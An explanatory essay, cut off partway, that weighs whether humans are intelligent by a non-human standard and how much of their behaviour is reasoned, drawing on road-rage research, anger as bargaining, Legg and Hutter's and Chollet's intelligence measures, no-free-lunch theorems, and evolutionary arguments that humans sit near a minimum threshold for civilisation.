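# How intelligent humans are in absolute terms, and how much of what they do is intelligent action

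## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Human intelligence is the set of mental abilities people use to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Psychologists mostly study it by comparing people with one another, and biologists by comparing people with other animals. Humans far surpass other animals in science, language and technology. This does not establish how intelligent they are by a standard not based on humans. Nor does it establish how much of their behaviour comes from reasoning, since a species can have an ability and seldom use it.

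People who doubt that humans rate highly on either count tend to run three claims together:

- The level claim: humans are intelligent relative to other animals, but not by an absolute standard.
- The drives claim: most human behaviour comes from drives, such as hunger, fear or the wish for status, and not from reasoning about goals.
- The projection claim: human behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how another intelligence would act.

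Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false, although the word "therefore" makes the projection claim look like a conclusion from the other two.

Each of the level, drives and projection claims can be true while the other two are false. One species might reason slowly about nearly everything it does, but hold only two or three steps in mind and be dim by an absolute standard. The level claim is true of it and the drives claim is false. Its behaviour may still be a decent guide to that of a cleverer mind, much as a weak chess player's games show what a strong player is trying to do, since both want checkmate. A second species might have a first-rate capacity for reasoning but mostly follow appetite and fear. The drives claim is then true and the level claim false, and the projection claim is also false if the other minds in question have the same appetites. A third species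 might be brilliant by any standard and reason constantly, but want something that no other mind wants. Only the projection claim is true of it, because anyone who generalised from its behaviour to other minds would be wrong.

Evidence that people act on impulse does not show that they are unintelligent, and a finding on either point does not show what a different kind of mind would do.

### A driver, and some definitions

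A car swerves in front of a driver, who has to brake. She can retaliate by tailgating or by overtaking and braking hard, or she can ease off and let it go.

Aggression on the road is ordinary behaviour. Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,020 American drivers, and 96% admitted to at least one of 21 aggressive behaviours in the previous year. Most of these drivers had pushed to get ahead or put others at risk, and 11% of the sample admitted to violence. Their reasons included teaching others how to behave and punishing them for bad driving, but they also said they generally coped with their anger unless something "triggered" them. The reasons suggest that drivers were pursuing an aim, while the talk of triggers suggests that they were reacting to a cue. Self-reports cannot show which explanation is right, because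 someone who has lashed out can easily supply a purpose afterwards. The best predictor of heavy aggression was how aggressively other people in the area drive, which does not fit either explanation well.

Deciding whether either response is intelligent requires a definition of intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that existing definitions are centred on humans, and borrows criteria for judging them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that definitions of words like this are more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong. A good one is fairly close to ordinary use, exact, useful to science and simple. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but unrelated to what people mean by the word. If Carnap is right, the level claim is neither true nor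 false until someone chooses a standard and defends it.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most widely applicable candidate definition. It combines the common features of earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also gave the idea a mathematical form. Abstract intelligence here means that ability, judged by a standard that isn't based on humans. Generality is the width of the range, meaning how many kinds of problem a mind can solve or learn to solve.

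Something has to determine what a thing's goal is, or whatever it does could be called its goal. *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, by the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, repeats Steven Pinker's question of whether a toadstool is brilliant because it is so good at staying where it is.

The remaining terms concern how a mind gets from a situation to an action.

- Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one believes. It passes no judgement on the goals.
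- Coherence is how well an agent's behaviour fits one stable set of goals or preferences. A driver who lets the matter go on Monday and gives chase on Tuesday, in the same circumstances, lacks it. A driver who gives chase every time may have plenty.
- A drive is a built-in motivation that pushes behaviour without a calculation of its purpose. The wish not to lose face is one.
- An emotion is a coordinated change in feeling, body and readiness to act, set off by something that matters to the person. Anger at the other car is an emotion; the concern for status behind it is a drive.
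- Reactive behaviour is behaviour that a cue sets off, whether or not the person wants its result at that moment.
- Goal-directed action changes when the value of its result changes, or when the action stops producing that result.

Habits complicate the drives claim. A habit is a learned response that a cue triggers even after its result has lost its value. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) treats habits and goals as separate systems that interact. Someone who goes to the old office out of habit on the first day of a new job is acting from neither a drive nor reasoning. Anna Salamon's forum essay *Humans are not automatically strategic* describes a would-be comedian who tries to improve by watching reruns of a *Garfield* cartoon. He acts with a goal in mind, but he fails at instrumental rationality because he never asks whether the cartoons help. The case is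 invented, but it shows that "people do not reason well about their goals" and "people act from drives" are different claims.

### When retaliating is intelligent, and when braking is

The first standard is the driver's own goals. By that standard, retaliation is instrumentally rational if it tends to bring about something she wants enough to accept the risk. If she wants the other man to drive better in future, retaliation works only if he notices her, understands what she objects to and changes his ways. He is also a stranger whom she will probably never meet again. Retaliation is risky too. *Driving anger dimensions and their relationship with aberrant driver behavior in Lebanon* found that anger went together with more violations and errors, although a survey of that kind cannot show which caused which. If her aim is to teach him, retaliation seems unlikely to be worth the risk.

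But if she wants to punish him for its own sake more than she wants to get home unhurt, the chase may serve her goals well. Anyone who calls it irrational is making a claim about what she really wants, and needs evidence for that claim.

If she brakes and lets it go, the first touch of the brake is probably reactive, because her foot moves before she has weighed anything. Letting the matter drop might be goal-directed, or it might come from fear or a habit of giving way. To count as goal-directed, it would have to vary with its consequences. She would brake less sharply or change lane if a lorry were close behind, and she would stop backing off if it no longer made her safer. Whether she crashes doesn't prove whether she reasoned well. Indiana Public Media (2023), in a popular account of this situation, describes the anger as an old threat response that a person can sometimes reason away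 once she recognises it. On that account, a single episode can contain both reactive and goal-directed behaviour, a few seconds apart.

### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Another standard, from Cosmides and Tooby, is how well a mechanism solves the problem it evolved to solve, regardless of what its owner wants. They call this dedicated intelligence. Bat sonar has it, and so does the desert ant's navigation, which adds up the turns and distances as the ant wanders in search of food and then brings it home in a straight line. The mechanism need not represent a goal. For example, a tick drops from its tree when it smells butyric acid, which only mammals give off, so it usually lands on an animal it can feed on.

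Improvisational intelligence adds to this components that exploit passing or novel local conditions. Their example is the !Kung San hunter of southern Africa, who tips his arrows with a poison found only in the larvae of one local species of beetle. Natural selection works on relationships that hold across a species' range for many generations. The link between that beetle and arrows is not such a relationship, so somebody had to work it out.

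The angry driver looks different in this light. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger*, a summary of research by Cosmides, Tooby and their colleagues, presents anger as a bargaining system. It starts up when a person infers that someone else gives her welfare too little weight, and it pushes her to impose costs or withhold benefits until he gives it more. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, set out the quantity at stake, the welfare trade-off ratio (WTR). One person will help another when

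WTR × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the other and c the cost to the helper. Say that staying in lane would have cost the man one unit of delay and spared the driver ten units of danger. He cut in anyway, so his ratio towards her is at most 0.1. Her anger is a response to that number, or to her guess at it.

If this is right, how angry people get should depend on the size of the harm, the size of the offender's gain, and whether he meant it. Experiments in six cultures, including the Shuar of Ecuador, supported this, as did Righi and Silva Júnior's replication with 225 people in Brazil. The same harm angered people less when the offender gained a lot from it than when he gained little. The Brazilian participants judged written scenarios, so the result concerns the anger they reported and is weak evidence of what they would do while driving.

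Even so, it is evidence against the view that anger is a blind reflex. If the driver learns that the man was rushing a bleeding child to hospital, her anger should fade. Her behaviour would still not pass the test for goal-directed action, because that test concerns the results of retaliating, while his motives bear on the cause of her anger. Whether she would also calm down on learning that retaliation never changes anyone's driving is a separate question.

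A mechanism can therefore be intelligent in the dedicated sense and still misfire in a particular case. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a male robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers because the feathers meet the conditions that trigger its defence against rivals. Similarly, a stranger on a motorway may trigger a system that evolved for bargaining with people one would meet again. Anger also doesn't always help in bargaining. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* points out that anger without the power to make others worse off may achieve nothing or bring retaliation. In the experiments in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, people whom the researchers had angered bargained worse, even though earlier studies had found that showing anger tends to win concessions.

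Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans can improvise, but they doubt that improvisation explains most of what humans do. They hold that "a very large proportion of human thought and action" owes its intelligent patterning to dedicated programs. One reason is that different problems have different standards of success. The criteria for choosing food, for example, would not help a creature choose a good mate. Another is combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of options as a plan gets longer. Ten options at each of six steps make a million plans, and a reasoner with no built-in assumptions about which to ignore cannot search them all. They suspect that human improvisation works only because it rests on many specialised systems, together with a way of marking where a piece of information holds. Knowing that the mushrooms in one place are edible, for example, is useful there but dangerous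 to apply three miles away.

This supports only part of the drives claim. The dedicated programs they describe include colour vision and the learning of grammar, which are not usually called drives. They don't think such programs make people stupid, either. They follow William James, who held that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. They also reject ranking species on a single scale, because a design can only be better or worse at a particular task. That objection applies to the level claim, which depends on such a scale, and equally to the claim that humans are near the top of it.

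Other writers give general reasoning a larger role. Kaufman, in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, points to the general factor in intelligence testing, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental task to do well on others. This tendency is hard to reconcile with a mind made up of separate specialists. He grants that Cosmides and Tooby leave room for the general factor. However, the factor describes differences between people, not how often they reason. A chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) argues that humans survived by causal reasoning and cooperation, and later applied the same abilities to abstract subjects. The philosopher Bence Nanay, in IAI's *Why Humans Are The Most Irrational Animals*, disputes the usual assumption that human irrationality comes from simple mechanisms shared with animals. He blames imagination, arguing that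 people make their biggest decisions by imagining their future selves in situations that they also have to imagine. His main example is his own choice between graduate schools, which is thin support, but the possibility matters because it would trace some human irrationality to the newest parts of the mind.

This disagreement is partly about how to count behaviour. If "most behaviour" means most of the separate things a person does in a day, reasoning will have a small share. If behaviour is weighted by its effect on the world, a few weeks of deliberate work on a vaccine may outweigh years of habit. The drives claim is much more plausible on the first reading, and neither side usually says which it means.

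### Which evidence bears on which claim

Formal theory can supply a standard for judging the level claim, and evolution and history can suggest whether humans are near the upper limit of intelligence or only just past a threshold. An AI system that outperforms people at a task shows that better performance than theirs is possible at that task. Experiments that compare people with apes or crows show how the species rank, but not how far any of them is from the upper limit. A list of human errors doesn't measure that distance either, unless we know how few errors a good mind would make.

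Testing the claim about drives requires experiments that change the value of an outcome, or cut the link between an act and its outcome, and then check whether behaviour changes too. Studies of patients with brain damage can show whether people decide well without emotion. Tests of consistent choice measure coherence and give only indirect evidence about drives, because a drive can also produce consistent choices.

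Testing the projection claim requires evidence about non-human minds, which can come from animals, AI systems, or formal arguments about what any agent with goals would do. Expert rankings used to judge whether more intelligent creatures behave more coherently are also relevant, though they record opinions. Intuition is a poor substitute for such evidence. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, warned that cognitive psychology could not become a rigorous science while intuition and folk psychology guided its research, and intuitions about unfamiliar minds are even less well founded.

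Evidence about humans can still test an assumption about human development that people also apply to machines. The forum post *Social agency* describes a common belief that trained agents' reflexes broaden into rules of thumb and then into a general ability to plan. The post expresses doubt that humans develop this way, and suggests that human planning is a collection of separate behaviours learned from other people. If that is correct, humans are not a precedent for this kind of development, though a machine might still develop that way.

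## Measuring intelligence without humans as the yardstick

Testing the level claim requires a numerical scale that covers humans, ants and computer programs. Legg and Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula.

### Universal intelligence

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. What earns the reward varies from one environment to the next, so it can stand for winning a game, solving a puzzle or getting food. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is

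Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
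- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments get the most weight.

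There are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. That is the right answer only if we prefer simpler rules, because the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58.

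Summing over so many environments also reduces the effect of luck. In another of their examples, a man points to a row of $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who says yes gets the note, and by the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say yes. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, and an agent that reasons this way will do better across environments generally.

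### A specialist and a generalist

Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low universal intelligence, because outside chess it cannot exploit even trivial patterns. A very basic learning program scores higher. An example with invented numbers shows how much such a ranking depends on the weights.

A simplified example has only three environments. In the alternating game, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it switches. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and earn a larger one on the way down. The third environment is chess. Rewards are scaled so that perfect play earns 1 in each. The specialist plays perfect chess and earns nothing elsewhere. The generalist remembers its last two moves and plans two moves ahead, which is enough for the first two games but useless at chess.

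| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 0 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Slide game | 0 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1/64 | 1/2 |

On machine A, the shortest programs for the three environments are 2, 3 and 6 bits long, though real programs would be far longer. The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.275, and the specialist scores 1/64, or about 0.016.

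Machine B is machine A with chess built in. The program "0" produces chess, and if a program starts with "1", machine B runs the rest as machine A would. Chess therefore takes one bit, and each of the other two games takes one bit more than on machine A. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.14, so their ranking has reversed even though neither agent behaves differently.

### What the formula leaves open

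The computer used to measure program length is called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter describe complexity as nearly independent of it, because switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. But a few bits were enough to reverse the ranking above. Legg and Hutter accept that the relative intelligence of agents can depend on the machine, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. They suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. A sensible rule would exclude Machine B, which is contrived, but someone still has to choose the rule, and that choice could decide a comparison between a human and a machine with different strengths.

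The score is also impossible to calculate, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments, with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses such a measure to grade letter puzzles. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12. Legg and Hutter call the results from human test-takers intuitively reasonable. But completing a series doesn't require acting on anything, so the test covers only part of what the formula describes.

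A human's universal intelligence is therefore unknown. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say how they would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They say people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. The highest possible score would go to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and every possible future before each action. Nobody could build AIXI, so humans and all other real agents score below it.

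*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving some environments more weight than others. Without it, the formula needs another justification for its weights.

### The cost of acquiring a skill

For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, performance is the wrong thing to measure. Engineers can give a system almost any skill by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. Given enough recorded play, a program that merely looked up the most similar past situation could master any video game. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

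value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the task's shortest adequate solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, relative to that solution's length. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that a system would still have to work out if it had those priors and the simplest program that was perfect in training. The full formula averages the result over the courses of training that lead to sufficient skill, weighted by their probability, and then over a chosen set of tasks.

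Suppose two learners become equally good at a card game. Both have priors of 0.1 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, but the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9. If we leave out value and skill, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure, the second learner is half as intelligent at this task, despite playing equally well.

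Chollet's account of generalisation also counts against a simple reliance on Occam's razor, because the simplest explanation of past data may leave out something that proves useful later. In one of his examples, a program learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". That rule mislabels the next case, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both earlier cases and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

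Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human. They would also call an absurdly large look-up table intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments. Their disagreement with Chollet is smaller than it looks, because his formula counts information, not brain size. Slow learners also do worse on Legg and Hutter's measure, because they miss rewards while learning.

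The two sides disagree more about which tasks should count. Chollet thinks that valuing one set of tasks over another is entirely subjective. He recommends tasks that matter to humans because he thinks we can't meaningfully assess any others at present. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes only knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, so a machine could beat humans on such a scale. But because the tasks are chosen for their relevance to humans, his measure cannot serve as the non-human standard that the level claim needs. It also relies on shortest programs, so it is no easier to compute exactly than Legg and Hutter's.

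Neither measure has settled the definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chen prefers a definition that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it.

### No free lunch

A theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready from 1997 can seem to show that no mind is really general. It concerns searching for good options. Let X be a finite set of options and Y a finite set of scores, and let each function f give every option a score. An algorithm tries m options without repeating any, and finds a sequence of scores, y. For any two algorithms A and B, any m and any y,

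Σ P(y | f, m, A) = Σ P(y | f, m, B), summed over every function f from X to Y

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) gives an equivalent version of the theorem. If every function is equally likely, the scores found by every algorithm have the same probability distribution, so no algorithm does better than random search on average.

Suppose there are three closed boxes, and each may or may not contain a coin. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, finding a coin in the first box reveals nothing about the other two, so intelligence doesn't help a searcher choose which box to open next.

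Igel and Toussaint give a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of functions if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for each function it contains, it also contains every function made by shuffling the scores among the options. For example, a set that contains "a coin in the first box only" must also contain "a coin in the second box only" and "a coin in the third box only".

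Few sets meet this condition. The eight arrangements of coins form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of them are closed under permutation. The proportion becomes negligible for larger problems, and Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to qualify. On a hill, for example, the ground a step away is usually at about the same height, so a walker looking for the summit can do well by going uphill. That strategy would be useless if the heights were shuffled at random, but real landscapes aren't like that. Chollet makes the same point about the universe, whose physical laws make some tasks far more likely to arise than others. Legg and Hutter add that the standard theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally.

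A structured world does not guarantee success. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that making some problems more likely than others does not by itself invalidate the theorem. An algorithm that does better than another on some distributions must do correspondingly worse on the rest, so its user needs a reason to think it suits the problems at hand. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that algorithms no longer perform equally well when simple problems are given more weight, but the advantage is limited.

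The theorem therefore shows that a mind's success depends on how well its assumptions fit its surroundings. How well human assumptions fit our world is an empirical question. Where the theorem applies, humans do exactly as well as every other searcher, so the theorem cannot support the claim that humans rank low.

### The dispute over human generality

In late 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the idea of general intelligence nonsense. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people reason in a circle when they define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it. In their view, evolution made us good at what survival required, and our abilities feel general only because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

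Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player in history. Programs that play far better than he does now run on ordinary computers and are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are difficult for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are much easier. Humans needed to be able to walk to survive, but they didn't need to be good at chess.

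The example proves that Carlsen is not near the upper limit at chess, and Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to treat what people find difficult as an objective scale. Neither shows that humans are narrow. Chess is a single environment, so mastering it added very little to Deep Blue's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet argues that people who play chess well must have used a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program instead shows the intelligence of the human engineers who wrote it.

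The tasks that Chollet collects are better evidence of human limits. People find it hard to plan more than a few years ahead or to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are very good at finding the shortest route through all of a few dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining dot. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. These failures are on tasks similar to ones people do well, as we would expect if perception evolved for navigation. Experiments can evidently reveal some of these limits even if people cannot sense them.

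Chollet regards human versatility as remarkable and compares it with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but they would not survive in most of the universe. On this view, human intelligence extends well beyond the problems that shaped it but covers only a small share of all conceivable problems.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis called brains "extremely general" but acknowledged that the no-free-lunch theorem puts a practical limit on any finite system. Goldfeder and colleagues report the argument that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough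 time and memory. On this account, a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that brains have this property, and that it would matter little if they did. Humans have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the numbers. There are 2^1024 functions that give a yes or no answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, which is more than a 1 followed by 300 zeros. But most of these functions have no pattern and can only be described by listing their answers, and no physical system could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. All minds therefore look narrow if every function counts equally, but the same human abilities could cover much of what counts if simpler functions were given more weight. This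 is the problem of the specialist and the generalist again, and Goldfeder and colleagues give no argument for counting every function equally.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a mind with finite energy, faced with infinitely many tasks, would have almost none to spend on each. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who learns arithmetic can use it in both cooking and navigation, and they accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Their objection that Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible has a similar weakness. No finite agent could do well in every computable environment, but a scale can be useful even if no agent reaches the top of it.

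Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn without practical limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are talking about what it can learn within those limits. The level claim is about humans as they are, so the limits apply. Goldfeder and colleagues make a good case that humans with these limits are not universal, but they do not show that humans are narrow compared with other minds that could exist.

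### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the fact that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop has this ability and understands nothing, so he adds a second kind of universality, the ability to create explanations by guessing and criticising the guesses, which he thinks humans have completely. He argues that a region of reality we could never explain would be the same to us as a realm of magic. Since it would affect the part we think we understand, we could not properly explain that part either. Other minds might think faster or remember more, but he thinks people could make up the difference with technology.

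The argument has some historical support. Mathematicians use algebra to prove theorems about four-dimensional spaces they cannot picture, and people use paper to multiply ten-digit numbers they can't multiply in their heads. A limit on unaided perception or memory is therefore not always a limit on understanding, though people who list human failures often overlook this. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation make humans more general, but he thinks the gain is incremental and falls short of universality.

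The weakest step is from "this can be explained" to "humans can explain it". An explanation might be finite and entirely natural, but too long for anyone to work through in a lifetime. People can store its parts on paper and have colleagues check them, but that may not be enough if understanding it requires someone to see at once how thousands of parts fit together. Deutsch could reply that people might one day enlarge their own memories, but the claim about humans' level of intelligence is about humans as they are now.

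Even if Deutsch is right, universality doesn't determine speed. A chess program might examine a million positions a second and spend three minutes on each move. A person could carry out the same steps with pencil and paper, but at one position a second, without sleep, each move would take nearly six years. A game of forty moves would take about 230 years, which is longer than anyone lives.

Both formal measures give higher scores to agents that need less experience to learn. In Legg and Hutter's original alternating game, the available reward halves each round, so an agent that needs ten rounds to notice the pattern has already missed about 99.9% of the total. On Chollet's measure, a learner that needs a hundred times as much experience as another to reach the same skill scores roughly a hundredth as much, if both began with negligible priors.

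Universality does not determine how well a mind thinks either. A poor explainer and a brilliant one might both reach the right theory eventually, but the poor one could spend centuries on bad guesses first and base its decisions on them in the meantime. If Deutsch is right, humans could eventually understand anything that another mind could. That would rule out one version of the level claim, but it is compatible with the argument that humans are only just intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation, since even the slowest possible universal explainer would be universal.

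## What evolution and history suggest about the human level

In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

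### The minimum-threshold argument

That remark is mostly conclusion. The blog post Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* supplies premises for it, and the argument goes roughly like this:

- Evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence gradually, over millions of years.
- Culture changes far faster than genes do.
- Starting a civilisation takes some minimum of intelligence, and a species that reaches the minimum will start one soon afterwards, by evolutionary standards.
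- A species in a young civilisation is therefore still close to the minimum.

According to the post, rat-like brains took about 50 million years to become chimp brains, which took only about 5 million more to become human. Farming began some 12,000 years ago. If intelligence rose steadily over those 5 million years, the time since farming began accounts for about 0.24% of the rise.

Humans could be close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation without being far below the maximum that physics allows. According to the post, the minimum and maximum are unlikely to be the same. That is reasonable, but it is a separate premise, and the dates are not evidence for it.

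In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, illustrates the space above human intelligence with a line that has a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end. He argues that the gap between the two people looks large to us because we only deal socially with other humans. In his view, their brains have the same parts, and a chimp couldn't tell which was the genius. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

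Yudkowsky is comparing brain designs, but the level claim is about what minds can achieve, and a small change in design might greatly change what a mind can achieve. Shared parts are also weak evidence, since a mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. His diagram is a good warning against mistaking the human range for the whole scale, but it doesn't show how far the scale extends, and he admits that his examples from the far end come from science fiction.

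### The long wait for farming

The archaeological record fits poorly with the idea that civilisation soon follows sufficient intelligence. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, dates *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago, and the first signs of symbolic thought and complex toolmaking to about 77,000 years ago. People lived in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East for at least 40,000 years before anyone there farmed. Farming then began independently in at least ten places within a few thousand years. People were growing wheat and barley in the Fertile Crescent by about 10,000 BCE, and maize in central Mexico within the next 3,000 years, although the sea had already cut the Americas off from Asia.

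The common ancestors of these separate populations were probably already clever enough, and something else was missing. It would be a strange coincidence if genetic change had pushed all the populations over the same threshold at almost the same time.

Climate is the obvious explanation for why farming began so late, because the last glacial period ended only about 12,000 years ago. The forum post *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012) adds that a city needs food it can store through bad years. The Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of large-seeded grasses and a long dry season that suited them. If so, the delay is not evidence about human brains. But there was an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, and nobody farmed then either. According to the post, people still depended on fish for a fatty acid the brain needs, until a genetic change about 80,000 years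 ago let them make it from other foods and move into drier country. A single genetic change is a weak explanation for the absence of farming across the whole species.

Continuing selection would explain the difference between the two warm periods and keep the threshold argument intact. A hundred thousand years is long enough for evolution to change a species, and if the change came before people spread around the world, it would also explain why farming began independently in several places. But the post finds no evidence that people became more intelligent in that time. Selection may not even have prevented a decline since then. Scientific American's *Homo (Sans) Sapiens* reports, with some mockery, a researcher's argument that random mutations are slowly eroding human intellect. If he were right, the founders of civilisation would have been more intelligent than we are.

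The remaining explanations are accumulated knowledge and population. Farmers were digging crude grain pits by 9500 BCE, but it took them until about 6000 BCE to develop buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years. If earlier inventions took as long to build on one another, a species could be clever enough for civilisation and still take a very long time to develop it. Small populations might have slowed progress further by losing skills as fast as they gained them. But simulations in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* suggest that scattered groups could maintain complex culture if they stayed in contact.

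These explanations weaken the argument but don't refute it. Suppose intelligence rose steadily over the two million years in which the human brain tripled in size. If it was 300,000 years ago that our ancestors first became clever enough to farm, only 15% of that rise came afterwards, and we are still fairly near the minimum. If it was a million years ago, half of the rise came afterwards. Bostrom's conclusion depends on that date, and we can't infer it from the start of farming if climate or missing knowledge could explain the delay.

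### Luck and ceilings

Perhaps intelligence didn't rise gradually. It is hard to tell from our own case because of what Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call an observation selection effect. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one planet in 10^1000, any beings who have it will find that it evolved on theirs. So we don't seem able to infer from our existence alone how often it evolves.

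Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain why. Heads creates ten people in numbered rooms, and tails creates a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. This cancels the evidence for heads from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

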